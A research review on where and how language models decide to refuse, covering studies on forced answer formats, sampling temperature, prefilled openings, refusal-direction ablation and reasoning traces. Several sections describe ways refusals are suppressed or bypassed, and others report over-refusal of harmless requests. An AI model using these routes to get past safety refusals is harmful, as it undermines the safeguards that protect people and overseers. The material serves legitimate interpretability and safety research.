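In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) kept each question's hazardous subject the same and changed the form of answer the prompt required. Their questions came from a public test of knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. They focused on questions that Llama 3.1 8B refused in most attempts when it could answer freely.

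When the prompt required an answer format that allowed no refusal, the probability of a typical refusal opening fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05. The model answered these questions correctly about as often as questions it never refused. It had the knowledge in both cases, and the format determined whether it answered.

The change was also visible at layer 11, well before the end of the network. When the model could answer freely, its states for these questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The restrictive format lowered this to 0.035–0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The format therefore seems to weaken the refusal signal as well as rule out the words the model usually uses to refuse. In Qwen3 8B, the similarities were near zero in both formats and the samples were small, so Epifantsev and colleagues consider that result only suggestive.

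They suggest that choosing an answer competes with refusing. To test this, they ablated the ten Llama attention heads that most supported the permitted answers. The probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. Some increase was inevitable, because the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.77 to about 0.65 and the probability of other tokens had to rise. An even redistribution would have raised the refusal opening only to about 0.01, so there seems to be some competition. But a refusal opening was still unlikely at 0.05, and the same ablation failed to restore refusals in Qwen.

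Epifantsev and colleagues didn't measure whether the harm signal stayed the same across formats, so their experiment isn't a clear case of failed routing. The format instruction came before the question, so it could have changed how the model represented the question. Measuring the harmfulness direction at the end of the question in both formats would help distinguish failed routing from a change in the harm signal.

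### A network with an explicit safety decision

In ordinary models, researchers have to infer the step from recognising harm to refusing. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) builds that step into Llama 3.2 1B. A module inserted halfway through the network computes a single number, z, from the prompt. A safety bit is 1, meaning safe, if z is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The bit stays fixed for the whole reply, and the upper layers receive it as an input.

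Feng and colleagues first trained the module to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. They then trained the upper layers on 9,000 ordinary instructions, each paired once with a helpful reply and a bit of 1, and once with a stock refusal and a bit of 0. Since the instruction was the same both times, the upper layers could learn to tell the two cases apart only by using the bit.

This design makes it possible to test detection and routing separately. Feng and colleagues either set the bit by hand or let the module choose it, and measured the replies to XSTest:

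| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 1B | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to "unsafe" | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set to "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit chosen by the module | 32.8% | 99.5% |

An "unsafe" bit always leads to a refusal, even when the request is harmless, so the poor result for harmless requests in the last row must come from detection. The module separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when they came from its training sources, but on XSTest it flagged about two thirds of the harmless requests, including the question about killing a Python process. Probes trained on similar collections have the same weakness. Flagging so many harmless requests also makes the model look more resistant to attacks than it is, since a model that refuses most alarming requests will refuse most attacks too. Even so, one attack succeeded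 20.4 percent of the time on one test set, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 0 to 0.7 percent.

With the bit set to "safe", the model still refused 39.0 percent of the harmful requests, almost as many as the original model. The bit can force a refusal, but setting it to "safe" does not switch off the refusals Llama had already learned. Those still depend on a process that nobody designed, and reading the bit does not reveal how that process works.

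## How much the first words of the reply still decide

When a model samples its reply, the same state at the last prompt token can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in another.

### One state, different outcomes

Suppose a reply could open in only two ways, one refusing and one complying, and the network scored the refusing opening 3 points higher. The probability of that opening would then depend only on the gap and the temperature T:

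probability of the refusing opening = 1 / (1 + e^(−3 / T))

At a temperature of 1, this gives a 95 percent probability of a refusing opening. At 2, the effective gap shrinks to 1.5 and the probability falls to 82 percent, although the model's state is the same. Over ten samples, the chance of at least one complying opening is 38 percent at a temperature of 1 and 87 percent at 2.

Most systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. If a system applied this rule after the temperature, with a total of 80 percent, the refusing opening would reach that total by itself even at a temperature of 2, so the complying opening could never appear. With a total of 95 percent, the complying opening would be impossible at a temperature of 1 but possible at 2. Whether a model refuses a given prompt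 can therefore depend on settings outside the network.

Real replies have more than two possible openings, and the opening doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. A model that samples an unusual first word may still refuse a few words later. Researchers have to measure how often sampling changes the outcome.

### How many refusals survive sampling

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. Each model first answered under greedy decoding, then ten more times at each of three temperatures. Three classifiers labelled the replies by majority vote. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9 percent of the greedy refusals remained refusals, with a range of 84.0 to 97.9 percent across combinations of model and data set.

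The table covers the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. It shows the share for which at least one of ten samples was coherent and not a refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
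| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Every model, then, had some prompts for which the prompt states did not determine the outcome, even at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The non-refusals were concentrated on some of the prompts. For harmful requests that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 6.2 percent of samples at a temperature of 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every request had the same chance of a non-refusal, ten samples would include at least one for about 47 percent of requests. The table gives 25.1 percent for all of Qwen2.5's refused prompts, mostly the same requests. So some refusals could easily have gone the other way, and many others were nearly certain. But ten samples can't show that a refusal is completely certain, because a prompt with a 5 percent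 chance of a non-refusal would produce ten refusals about 60 percent of the time.

These figures don't measure harmful replies, because the refused prompts include harmless ones, for which a non-refusal is an improvement. The labels also lean slightly towards refusal. The classifiers' labels matched the majority view of three human annotators on 45 of 50 replies, and the classifiers labelled the other five as refusals when most of the annotators did not.

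Temperature changed the wording of refusals much more than it changed the outcome. Among Qwen2.5's samples for harmful requests, the share that opened with a stock refusal phrase fell from 72.5 percent at a temperature of 1 to 47.3 percent at 2, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent. If refusal depended on one particular opening, the model should have refused far less often when that opening became less common. Evidently the model can start a refusal in several ways, and the stored prompt still makes refusal more likely when sampling doesn't produce the usual opening.

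Part of this result depends on the classifiers, though. Replies that contained none of the listed phrases, and that only the classifiers labelled as refusals, rose from 6.5 to 18.5 percent of samples. Some of these replies advise against something without openly declining, and classifier labels are most likely to differ from a person's judgement on such replies.

### When refusing words become the leading prediction

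The researchers also examined how the words of a refusal form inside Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 blocks. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring step to the state after an earlier block, skipping the remaining blocks. This ranks the possible next tokens at that depth.

They applied the lens to 17 greedy refusals, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". After block 18, "sorry" was not the top prediction in any of them. It was the top prediction in 14 after block 22 and in all 17 by block 23. The researchers warn that this does not identify a causal decision point. A word can become the top prediction late in the network because of something a much earlier block computed.

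The lens readings are also taken partway through the reply, when the model has written "I'm" and is predicting "sorry". "I'm" could also begin "I'm happy to help", so the lens shows how the third token of the reply forms, not what the model computed while processing the prompt. The evidence that a refusal can be read before it is worded comes from the study's probe at the last prompt token. For Qwen2.5, the researchers used a probe at layer 22, about as deep as the point where "sorry" becomes the top prediction. The refusal signal therefore appears earlier in the text than the word, but these results don't show that it forms in an earlier layer.

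#### What happens when a sample leaves the usual opening

The researchers then measured the share of the first four reply positions at which two sparse autoencoder features, one in block 19 and one in block 27, were active. Both features were more active when Qwen2.5's reply opened with a refusal. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered the share from 32.7 to 28.9 percent for the block 19 feature and from 48.7 to 41.4 percent for the block 27 feature. The share hardly changed for control features that were active about as often overall.

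The drop came from samples that left the greedy opening. For 91 harmful prompts with a standard greedy refusal, samples at a temperature of 2 fell into three groups:

| First words of the sample | Share of samples | Positions where the block 27 feature was active |
|---|---|---|
| The same four tokens as the greedy reply | 57% | 56.1% |
| A known refusal phrase in other words | 19% | 26.3% |
| No known refusal phrase | 24% | Not given separately |

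The drop is hard to interpret because the replies in the middle row still open as refusals, yet the feature is active less than half as often as in the first row. The refusal behind them may be weaker and more likely to fail later. But the feature may largely track the stock phrase, since an automatic description links it to refusal-style wording.

Kwon met a similar problem when measuring how far the model's state at the start of the reply lay along a harm direction. The value was 2.80 when the model began its own refusal, and 0.22 when it had to continue from a supplied opening (first words fixed by someone else). This drop is not clear evidence that the refusal was giving way, because a harmless supplied opening on an unrelated subject lowered the value further, to −0.82.

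Kwon treats the measurement only as an illustration, because a reading at a reply position partly reflects the token at that position. Readings at prompt positions avoid this problem, since the prompt states are the same whichever reply follows.

### Replies that open as if complying

If refusals usually formed during writing, many replies should begin as answers and turn into refusals later. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* counts such cases. The seven models produced 8,512 greedy refusals, most of which opened with a phrase on the study's list. Two language models classified the openings of the 766 refusals that the method had at least once failed to hold back from sampling, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements.

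Only 31 of the refusals generated with greedy decoding (0.36 percent) opened as if complying and then explicitly declined. Two small Gemma 4 models produced 24 of them and Llama 3.1 produced six. The explicit refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the reply.

In 29 of the 31 replies, the model declined before giving any of the requested content. It typically offered to help with a broad task, such as creative writing, and then declined the specific one, such as fake reviews. Such an offer may just be a polite preface to a refusal that the prompt pass had already made likely. The other two replies gave part of the requested content and then stopped.

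Far more of the unusual openings were indirect. Many stated the assistant's purpose or expressed sympathy, and others objected to the request. A search for stock phrases would miss these refusals or place their start too late, even though their first words don't suggest compliance.

When the models sampled replies to the 31 prompts at a temperature of 2, 104 of 310 replies (about a third) did not refuse, compared with an average of around 8 percent for all prompts refused under greedy decoding. The rate was similarly high for prompts whose refusals had other unlisted openings, so the complying first words may not be what made these refusals less consistent.

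The count of 31 probably understates how often models stop partway. Replies were cut off at 128 tokens, so a refusal that began on the second page of a story would not appear. A reply that supplied most of the content before declining might also not have been counted as a refusal. And the prompts were mostly direct requests, in which any harm is visible from the start. Late refusals may be more common in long tasks where the harmful part appears only later.

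### Why training acts mostly on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its reply. They call this shallow safety alignment and propose it as an explanation for why so much depends on the opening.

To test this, they took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They gave the same text to a base model and to the chat model trained from it, and compared the two models' predictions for each successive token of the answer. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

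KL = sum over all tokens of p(chat) × log( p(chat) / p(base) )

Suppose again that only two continuations are possible. If the chat model gives the refusing one 95 percent and the base model gives it 20 percent, the divergence is about 1.34. If the chat model later gives some word 90 percent and the base model gives it 88 percent, the divergence is about 0.002. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in both the Llama and Gemma models they tested.

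Results from base models suggest why changing the opening is enough. When the researchers did not supply the first words, the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 and 85.4 percent of the requests. When they fixed the first words as "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. The models had learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts by declining usually goes on to decline. If further training makes a model choose such an opening, this learned pattern can produce the rest of the refusal.

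Qi and colleagues also explain why ordinary training has little effect past the first words of a reply. It gives the model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. In the stage that uses example replies, people supply the examples, and they rarely write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In the later stage, the model earns a score on replies it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it almost never gets a low score for continuing one.

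The divergence measurement is imperfect evidence for this account because later words in any text are easier to predict. Two related models will therefore tend to agree more as an answer goes on, however their training differs. The experiment with fixed openings doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

Shallow training is compatible with a refusal signal in the prompt pass. The first reply token depends entirely on the state at the last prompt token, so training that changes the first reply token's probabilities must change either what the prompt pass computes or how the network converts the result into words. "Shallow" describes how far into the reply the effect of training reaches, not how early or in how many layers the model computes the refusal.

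The rest of a reply depends heavily on the words already written. Kwon and others found that a supplied opening can override a harm signal that stays unchanged at the prompt positions.

### Training that reaches further into the reply

Qi and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This made the chat model differ more from the base model at later positions, and often made it harder to divert. How late a reply can still turn into a refusal therefore depends partly on the training data, so results from one generation of models may not hold for another.

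*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from presenting training examples in stages. The study measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method, about 2.7 times as high. Suppression summed over the whole reply about tripled, so the staged method seems to have strengthened the effect throughout the reply, not specifically at later positions. The practical result is much the same for a reply that has already begun, since its later tokens are still suppressed more strongly than with standard training.

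*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tests whether models already carry a harm signal in the middle of a reply. The method inserts the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into an unfinished reply, then probes the model's states at those tokens. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to separate there as the reply grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the last token the model had written and at an inserted line break.

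This fits the earlier evidence that models gather safety-related information at the template. It also suggests that a model can continue a harmful reply even when the information needed to recognise the harm is available to it. However, inserting tokens makes the model do new computation at those positions. A clear signal there shows that the model can assess the reply when the inserted tokens prompt it to, but it may not have done so while writing.

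### Recognising a request only after starting to answer

The replies considered so far could all result from the model recognising harm in the prompt. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a different case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt disguised the subject of a dangerous request. The model worked out the hidden word, began to comply, and then refused at the start of the next sentence.

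The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active internal feature contributed to an output token. When a user made the same request openly, features for the dangerous subject and the requested act combined as the model processed the prompt. They activated more general features for harmful requests, which made the model more likely to begin its reply with "I", as most of its refusals do.

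When the request was disguised, this combination did not happen before the reply. The model assembled the hidden word from separate pieces that each influenced the output, and no internal feature represented the whole word beforehand. Even after the word appeared in the reply, two features related to harmful requests or refusal reached only about 30 and 10 percent of their levels for the undisguised request.

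The change came when the model restated the request in its own words, and features for the specific dangerous request rose to roughly 80 percent of their usual level. To test whether their earlier absence explained the delay, the researchers artificially activated one of these features at ten times its later strength as soon as the hidden word appeared. The model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the subject in general did not make refusal the most likely outcome, so the model seems to have lacked the connection between the subject and what the user wanted done with it.

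Recognition did not lead straight to refusal. Just after restating the request, the model had only about a 5 percent chance of breaking off to begin a refusal with "I". Once it started giving specifics, it was very likely to continue to the end of the sentence or clause. Features that mark the start of a new sentence then helped to produce "However", and the refusal followed. The need to stay grammatical and consistent with the text so far had apparently delayed the refusal.

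The role of the sentence break is less certain than this sequence suggests. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features but kept the attention patterns fixed, the model usually refused without the "However". When they let the attention patterns change, it went on complying. The important step must therefore involve attention, which their graphs do not explain. The graphs also can't show why a feature stayed inactive, so they don't explain why the model failed to make the connection sooner. This single prompt, chosen because the disguise partly worked, shows that a refusal can originate during writing, but not how often that happens.

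The same pull towards consistency can prolong a refusal. In *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) studied a model's reply to a disguised but harmless question about how to detect a dangerous device. The model refused, saying that it did not give advice about creating such devices. According to the attribution graph, the opening had already committed the sentence to a refusal, and the model then filled in an activity that it would normally refuse to help with. When they strongly suppressed the refusal features, the model instead continued the sentence with an accurate description of the question. The result, which they present as preliminary, suggests that the first words can shape what the model writes about a request as well as whether it answers.

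## Refusal in models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and fixed markers separate the two. "Before generation" can therefore mean before the trace, when the model has only processed the prompt, or before the visible answer, when it has also written the trace. A refusal that forms halfway through the trace is "before generation" only in the second sense.

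In a model that reasons before answering, the state at the last prompt token predicts the first word of the trace, which is often the same whether the model later refuses or complies. The state that must favour an opening such as "Sorry" comes at the end of the trace, where the model can attend to everything it has written, perhaps including a sentence saying that it must refuse. A refusal signal at the end of the prompt is therefore more informative in a reasoning model than in one that answers directly, because it can't simply be a prediction of the refusal's first word.

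### How much depends on the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a larger one. These were Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and two small versions of DeepSeek's R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned partly by reinforcement learning and was trained to reason about safety policies in its trace.

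The main data set held 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, from five public collections. GPT-OSS refused so many of these that the researchers added 500 more borderline prompts for this experiment. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and then five answers per trace, so most prompts had 25 answers. GPT-OSS-20B also scored all the answers, including its own, without seeing the traces. A refusal scored 0, and other answers scored up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they were.

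The researchers then compared two standard deviations. The first covers the scores of all the answers to a prompt. The second covers only the answers that follow the same trace, and is averaged over the traces. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The first standard deviation is 0.5, but the second is 0 because the trace determines the score.

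| Model | Average score | Spread given the prompt alone | Spread given a fixed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the spread in every model, but this measure tends to fall even when the trace has no influence. Suppose there are five traces with five answers each, and 24 of the 25 answers score 0 while one scores 1. The overall spread is about 0.20. The trace with the odd answer has a spread of 0.40 and the other four have none, so the average within a trace is 0.08, about 60 percent lower, although one odd answer is no evidence that the trace mattered. This effect could partly explain the falls of 38 to 49 percent in the first three models, but the fall of 93 percent in GPT-OSS is too large to be explained this way.

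Individual prompts give better evidence. Each model had some prompts with a spread near 0.5 overall but near 0 within each trace. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the chance of all five answers agreeing within each of five traces would be about one in a million. For these prompts, the trace determined the outcome, not the prompt pass.

The figure of 0.003 for GPT-OSS means that its answer almost always follows from its trace. It doesn't show when the outcome was settled, because a trace that ends with "must refuse" would determine the answer even if the model reached that conclusion late. The low spread of 0.045 before the trace is fixed also doesn't show that GPT-OSS decides while reading the prompt, since different traces can all lead to the same decision.

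### Where in the trace the outcome forms

To locate the decision, the researchers cut traces after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and a new answer, ten times from each cut. If the ten answers disagree when the cut comes after the second sentence but agree when it comes after the third, the third sentence determined the answer.

In the R1 Llama model, the spread dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS, it fell gradually over the whole trace.

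The researchers then supplied opening sentences from the R1 Llama model's own traces and let it continue 15 times from each. Sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request, two such sentences led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The R1 Qwen model averaged 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two sentences. Both models learned from R1's traces and may have picked up the same associations from them, but the researchers did not test R1 itself.

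For these results, the researchers drew 32 prompts for each of the two models from those with a spread of at least 0.43 given the prompt alone and at most 0.03 given the trace. The prompt pass had therefore left the outcome undecided for every prompt in the experiment. The experiment shows where the outcome forms in such cases, but not how common they are. The low average spread in GPT-OSS suggests that they are uncommon in that model.

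For the R1 Llama model, the pattern resembles the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues found in chat models, except that the decisive first words are in the reasoning trace instead of the reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. The comparison with GPT-OSS can't establish this, because GPT-OSS is also larger and had explicit safety training.

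### What the state predicts before the trace

The best evidence for an earlier decision comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), which tested Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Ai2's Olmo 3 7B Think and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, and a vote among four classifiers determined whether the answer was labelled a refusal. A linear probe then predicted that label from the model's final-layer state at the first token of its reasoning trace.

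Across all prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.897 to 0.971. The paper's headline range is lower, 0.84 to 0.95, and appears to come from scoring the harmful and harmless prompts separately. Separate scoring is the more useful test, because a probe that detected only whether a request was harmful would score about 0.5 within either group. A probe given only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information came from the model's internal state rather than the word itself.

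The researchers also fitted probes at 20 positions in the prompt. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. Some rise is inevitable, since the model's state partway through a request contains no information about the words that follow. But the result shows that much of the information is present by the end of the prompt, before the model writes any of its trace.

The probe's predictions were still imperfect, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) between 76 and 88 percent. The final-layer state at the first trace token helps to predict the next few words, and in the R1 Llama model the opening sentence could decide whether the model refused, so the probe might partly detect which opening is coming. The experiment doesn't test whether changing the signal would change the answer.

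#### Whether later reasoning changes the outcome

Ri and colleagues next cut traces at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of their length and sampled eight answers from each partial trace. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This measure is 0 when all the answers agree, 1 when they split evenly and 0.44 when they split seven to one. At 20 percent of the trace, average disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further as the partial traces grew longer.

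They conclude that later thinking rarely changes the direction set at the start, but low disagreement alone can't prove this. If the model had to answer directly from the shortened trace, as the description suggests, it could comply every time when given 20 percent of the trace and refuse every time when given all of it. Disagreement would then be zero at both points, even though the answer had changed.

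The researchers compared each model with reasoning on and off, sampling 32 answers per prompt in each mode and recording the majority outcome. Reasoning changed that outcome for 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. It did not make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both, and the other three models tended to comply more with both.

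The researchers also checked whether the traces switched between refusal and compliance. They had three other language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15 to 34 percent of traces switched sides. To test whether a switch affected the answer, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71 and 92 percent of switches had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95 percent of the answers already had the same outcome. Of the switches that did have a significant effect, 87 to 98 percent moved the answers in the same direction as the text.

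This is compatible with the gradual change that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS, because they chose prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all kinds of prompt. In most cases the outcome is nearly settled at or soon after the start of the trace, but in a minority the reasoning still decides it.

### Signals during the trace

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found a larger role for the trace. They studied models that were less safe after reasoning training and had received no further safety training. They used a probe to predict, from the final-layer state at the end of each sentence in the trace, whether the answer to a harmful request would be safe, which usually meant a refusal. They measured the probe's performance by F1, which combines the share of safe answers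 that it finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct.

For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Guessing at the base rate scored 27 in a similar test, so the prompt alone carried some information about the outcome, and the trace added a good deal more. The decision may still have been forming during the trace, or it may already have been made and become easier to read. The probe doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Chan and colleagues note that the relationship may be only a correlation.

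The probe also did better than every monitor that read the text of the trace. With 100 training examples, it beat GPT-4.1 and a group of seven graduate students. A model might call a request illegal in its trace and then help with it anyway, so the wording of the trace did not reliably predict the answer.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe to the final-layer state and used its output as a refusal score at each position in the reasoning trace. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose to a plateau about as high as in safer models, then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop.

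The drop is partly built into the measurement, because the final layer at the end of the trace is predicting the first word of the answer. The high plateau is more informative, but it may not represent an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary ones that were answered, so it could be detecting harm instead. If so, these models recognise the harm throughout the trace but do not refuse at the end.

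Yin and colleagues also identified a small set of attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the end of the trace. Ablating about 3 percent of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. When they ended the trace early, the score dropped less and the models refused more often. Something the models do late in the trace therefore helps prevent refusals they could otherwise produce.

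### Removing a refusal direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues also applied Arditi and colleagues' ablation method to their four reasoning models. They computed each direction from requests that the model consistently refused and requests that it consistently answered. One version of the direction used the model's states at the template tokens after the prompt, and the other used the average of its states over the whole trace.

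Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent of their original value, whereas in chat models it had hardly changed most general test scores. The researchers conclude that a single direction doesn't separate refusal from general ability as cleanly in reasoning models as in chat models.

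Two features of the experiment may contribute to this. The researchers applied the ablation at every token, so small errors could build up over a long trace. They also gave unfinished outputs a score of 0, the same as a refusal. This avoids exaggerating the effect of ablation, but it counts a model that never finishes its trace as still refusing.

The reasoning trace can also preserve a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that steering worked much better when the model wrote a new trace while being steered than when the original trace stayed in place. A trace written under steering also kept part of the effect after the steering stopped. The study covers one distilled model and 100 requests, but it suggests that refusal depends on both the model's state and the text it has already written.

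*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports three separable directions in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. One represents harmfulness before the model starts to reason, one represents whether the reasoning trace fits the prompt, and one is a standard refusal direction. The refusal direction separated the data best, but here too a readable signal did not reliably control behaviour.

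### What reasoning training does to refusal

Training a model to reason can make it refuse less. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that the training masks the safety mechanisms without removing them. The R1 Llama model gave harmful answers to 29 percent of AdvBench requests. A method that changes only the prompt, adding examples of safe behaviour, reduced this to 1 percent, so the model could still refuse. Its score on a school mathematics test also fell, from 88 to 77 percent.

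Li and colleagues then removed the parts of the network that mattered most for reasoning problems, but kept those that mattered for a set of safety examples. The rate of harmful answers fell clearly in both R1 models they tested, while removing a random 20 percent had no such effect. This supports their claim that reasoning ability interferes with refusal. But they chose which parts to keep using data built from AdvBench, one of the two collections they used to measure safety, so the method may have favoured refusing those requests.

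It is also unclear where the safety mechanisms that Li and colleagues recovered came from. They describe the R1 models as not built on safety-trained models, so the R1 models may have learned to refuse from R1's own traces during distillation. If so, reasoning training supplied part of the mechanisms it is supposed to have masked.

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, searched reasoning traces for signs of what keeps an answer safe. Passages in which the model writes questions to itself, such as whether a request violates a safety policy, were common in traces that led to safe answers and nearly absent from traces that led to unsafe ones. They were also the passages most likely to lead directly into a statement of refusal.

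This correlation doesn't show that the questions cause the refusals, since a model that is already likely to refuse may generate more of them. Kim and colleagues tested the effect by inserting safety reminders when the model was unusually confident about its next word. For the R1 Qwen model, the share of JailbreakBench answers that a classifier judged safe rose from 53 to 90 percent.

Ri and colleagues tested the same method on other models and measured refusals of harmless requests too:

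| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% |

The inserted reminders affect the outcome, so text in the trace can cause refusals. But they also made all four models refuse more harmless requests. In Phi-4, refusals of harmless requests rose by 31.9 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by only 14.0. The reminders seem to increase refusals in general more than they help the model judge the request.

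### Reasoning on and off in commercial models

Most of these experiments need access to a model's internal states, which restricts them to open models, usually small ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares behaviour with reasoning switched on and off in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models. Switching reasoning on or off changed the refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points in any of the four.

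Such a small change could mean that the prompt pass settled most refusals. It could also mean that reasoning turned some refusals into answers and about as many answers into refusals. Distinguishing the two would require sampling the same prompts repeatedly in both modes, as in the experiment by Ri and colleagues. In Qwen3 32B, reasoning changed the style of refusals far more than their number. The share of refusals with no stated reason fell from 18.3 to 8.9 percent, and the share with an ethical reason rose from 75.4 to 82.9 percent.

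## Whether the refusal text reports what caused the refusal

A refusal usually declines first and gives a reason afterwards, as in "I can't help with that, because someone could get hurt." The stated reason can't have caused the words before it, but it may still describe their cause correctly. The same stored information may produce both the refusal and the stated reason, or the model may write whatever reason most often follows such an opening in its training data. The reply could be identical in both cases, and evidence that the refusal began while the model was processing the prompt doesn't show which one occurred. Reasons in a reasoning trace are different, since they precede the answer and can influence it.

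Many refusals give no reason that could be checked against the cause. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that 70 percent gave an ethical reason, 6 percent cited a policy, 1 percent cited a lack of ability and 23 percent gave no reason. The share of refusals that include an explanation can also change while the refusal rate changes little. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pooled refusals from five open models. On one test set, 38.0 percent of 702 baseline refusals included an explanation based on a principle, compared with 60.6 percent of 632 refusals under the study's own method. On medical and financial questions, more than 90 percent of refusals included one in both conditions.

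Training may also preserve explanations because people like them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment with about 600 participants, found that people viewed refusals less negatively when they came with an explanation. If the people who rate replies for training share this preference, training will reward plausible reasons, which raters can't check against the model's internal state.

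### Asking a model to predict its own refusals

A model with access to the state that makes it refuse should be able to predict its refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model saw a request, predicted whether it would refuse, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and judged how harmful the request was. It then received the same request in a new conversation, and an automated classifier labelled the reply. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

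The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each had two paraphrases, which gave 900 predictions for every model except Llama, which had somewhat more.

| Model | Correct predictions | Calibration error | Correct at highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% |
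| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Llama was less accurate when it was most confident than overall. When Gondil counted only full refusals as refusals, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 percentage points in the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-5.2 was right only 56.8 percent of the time.

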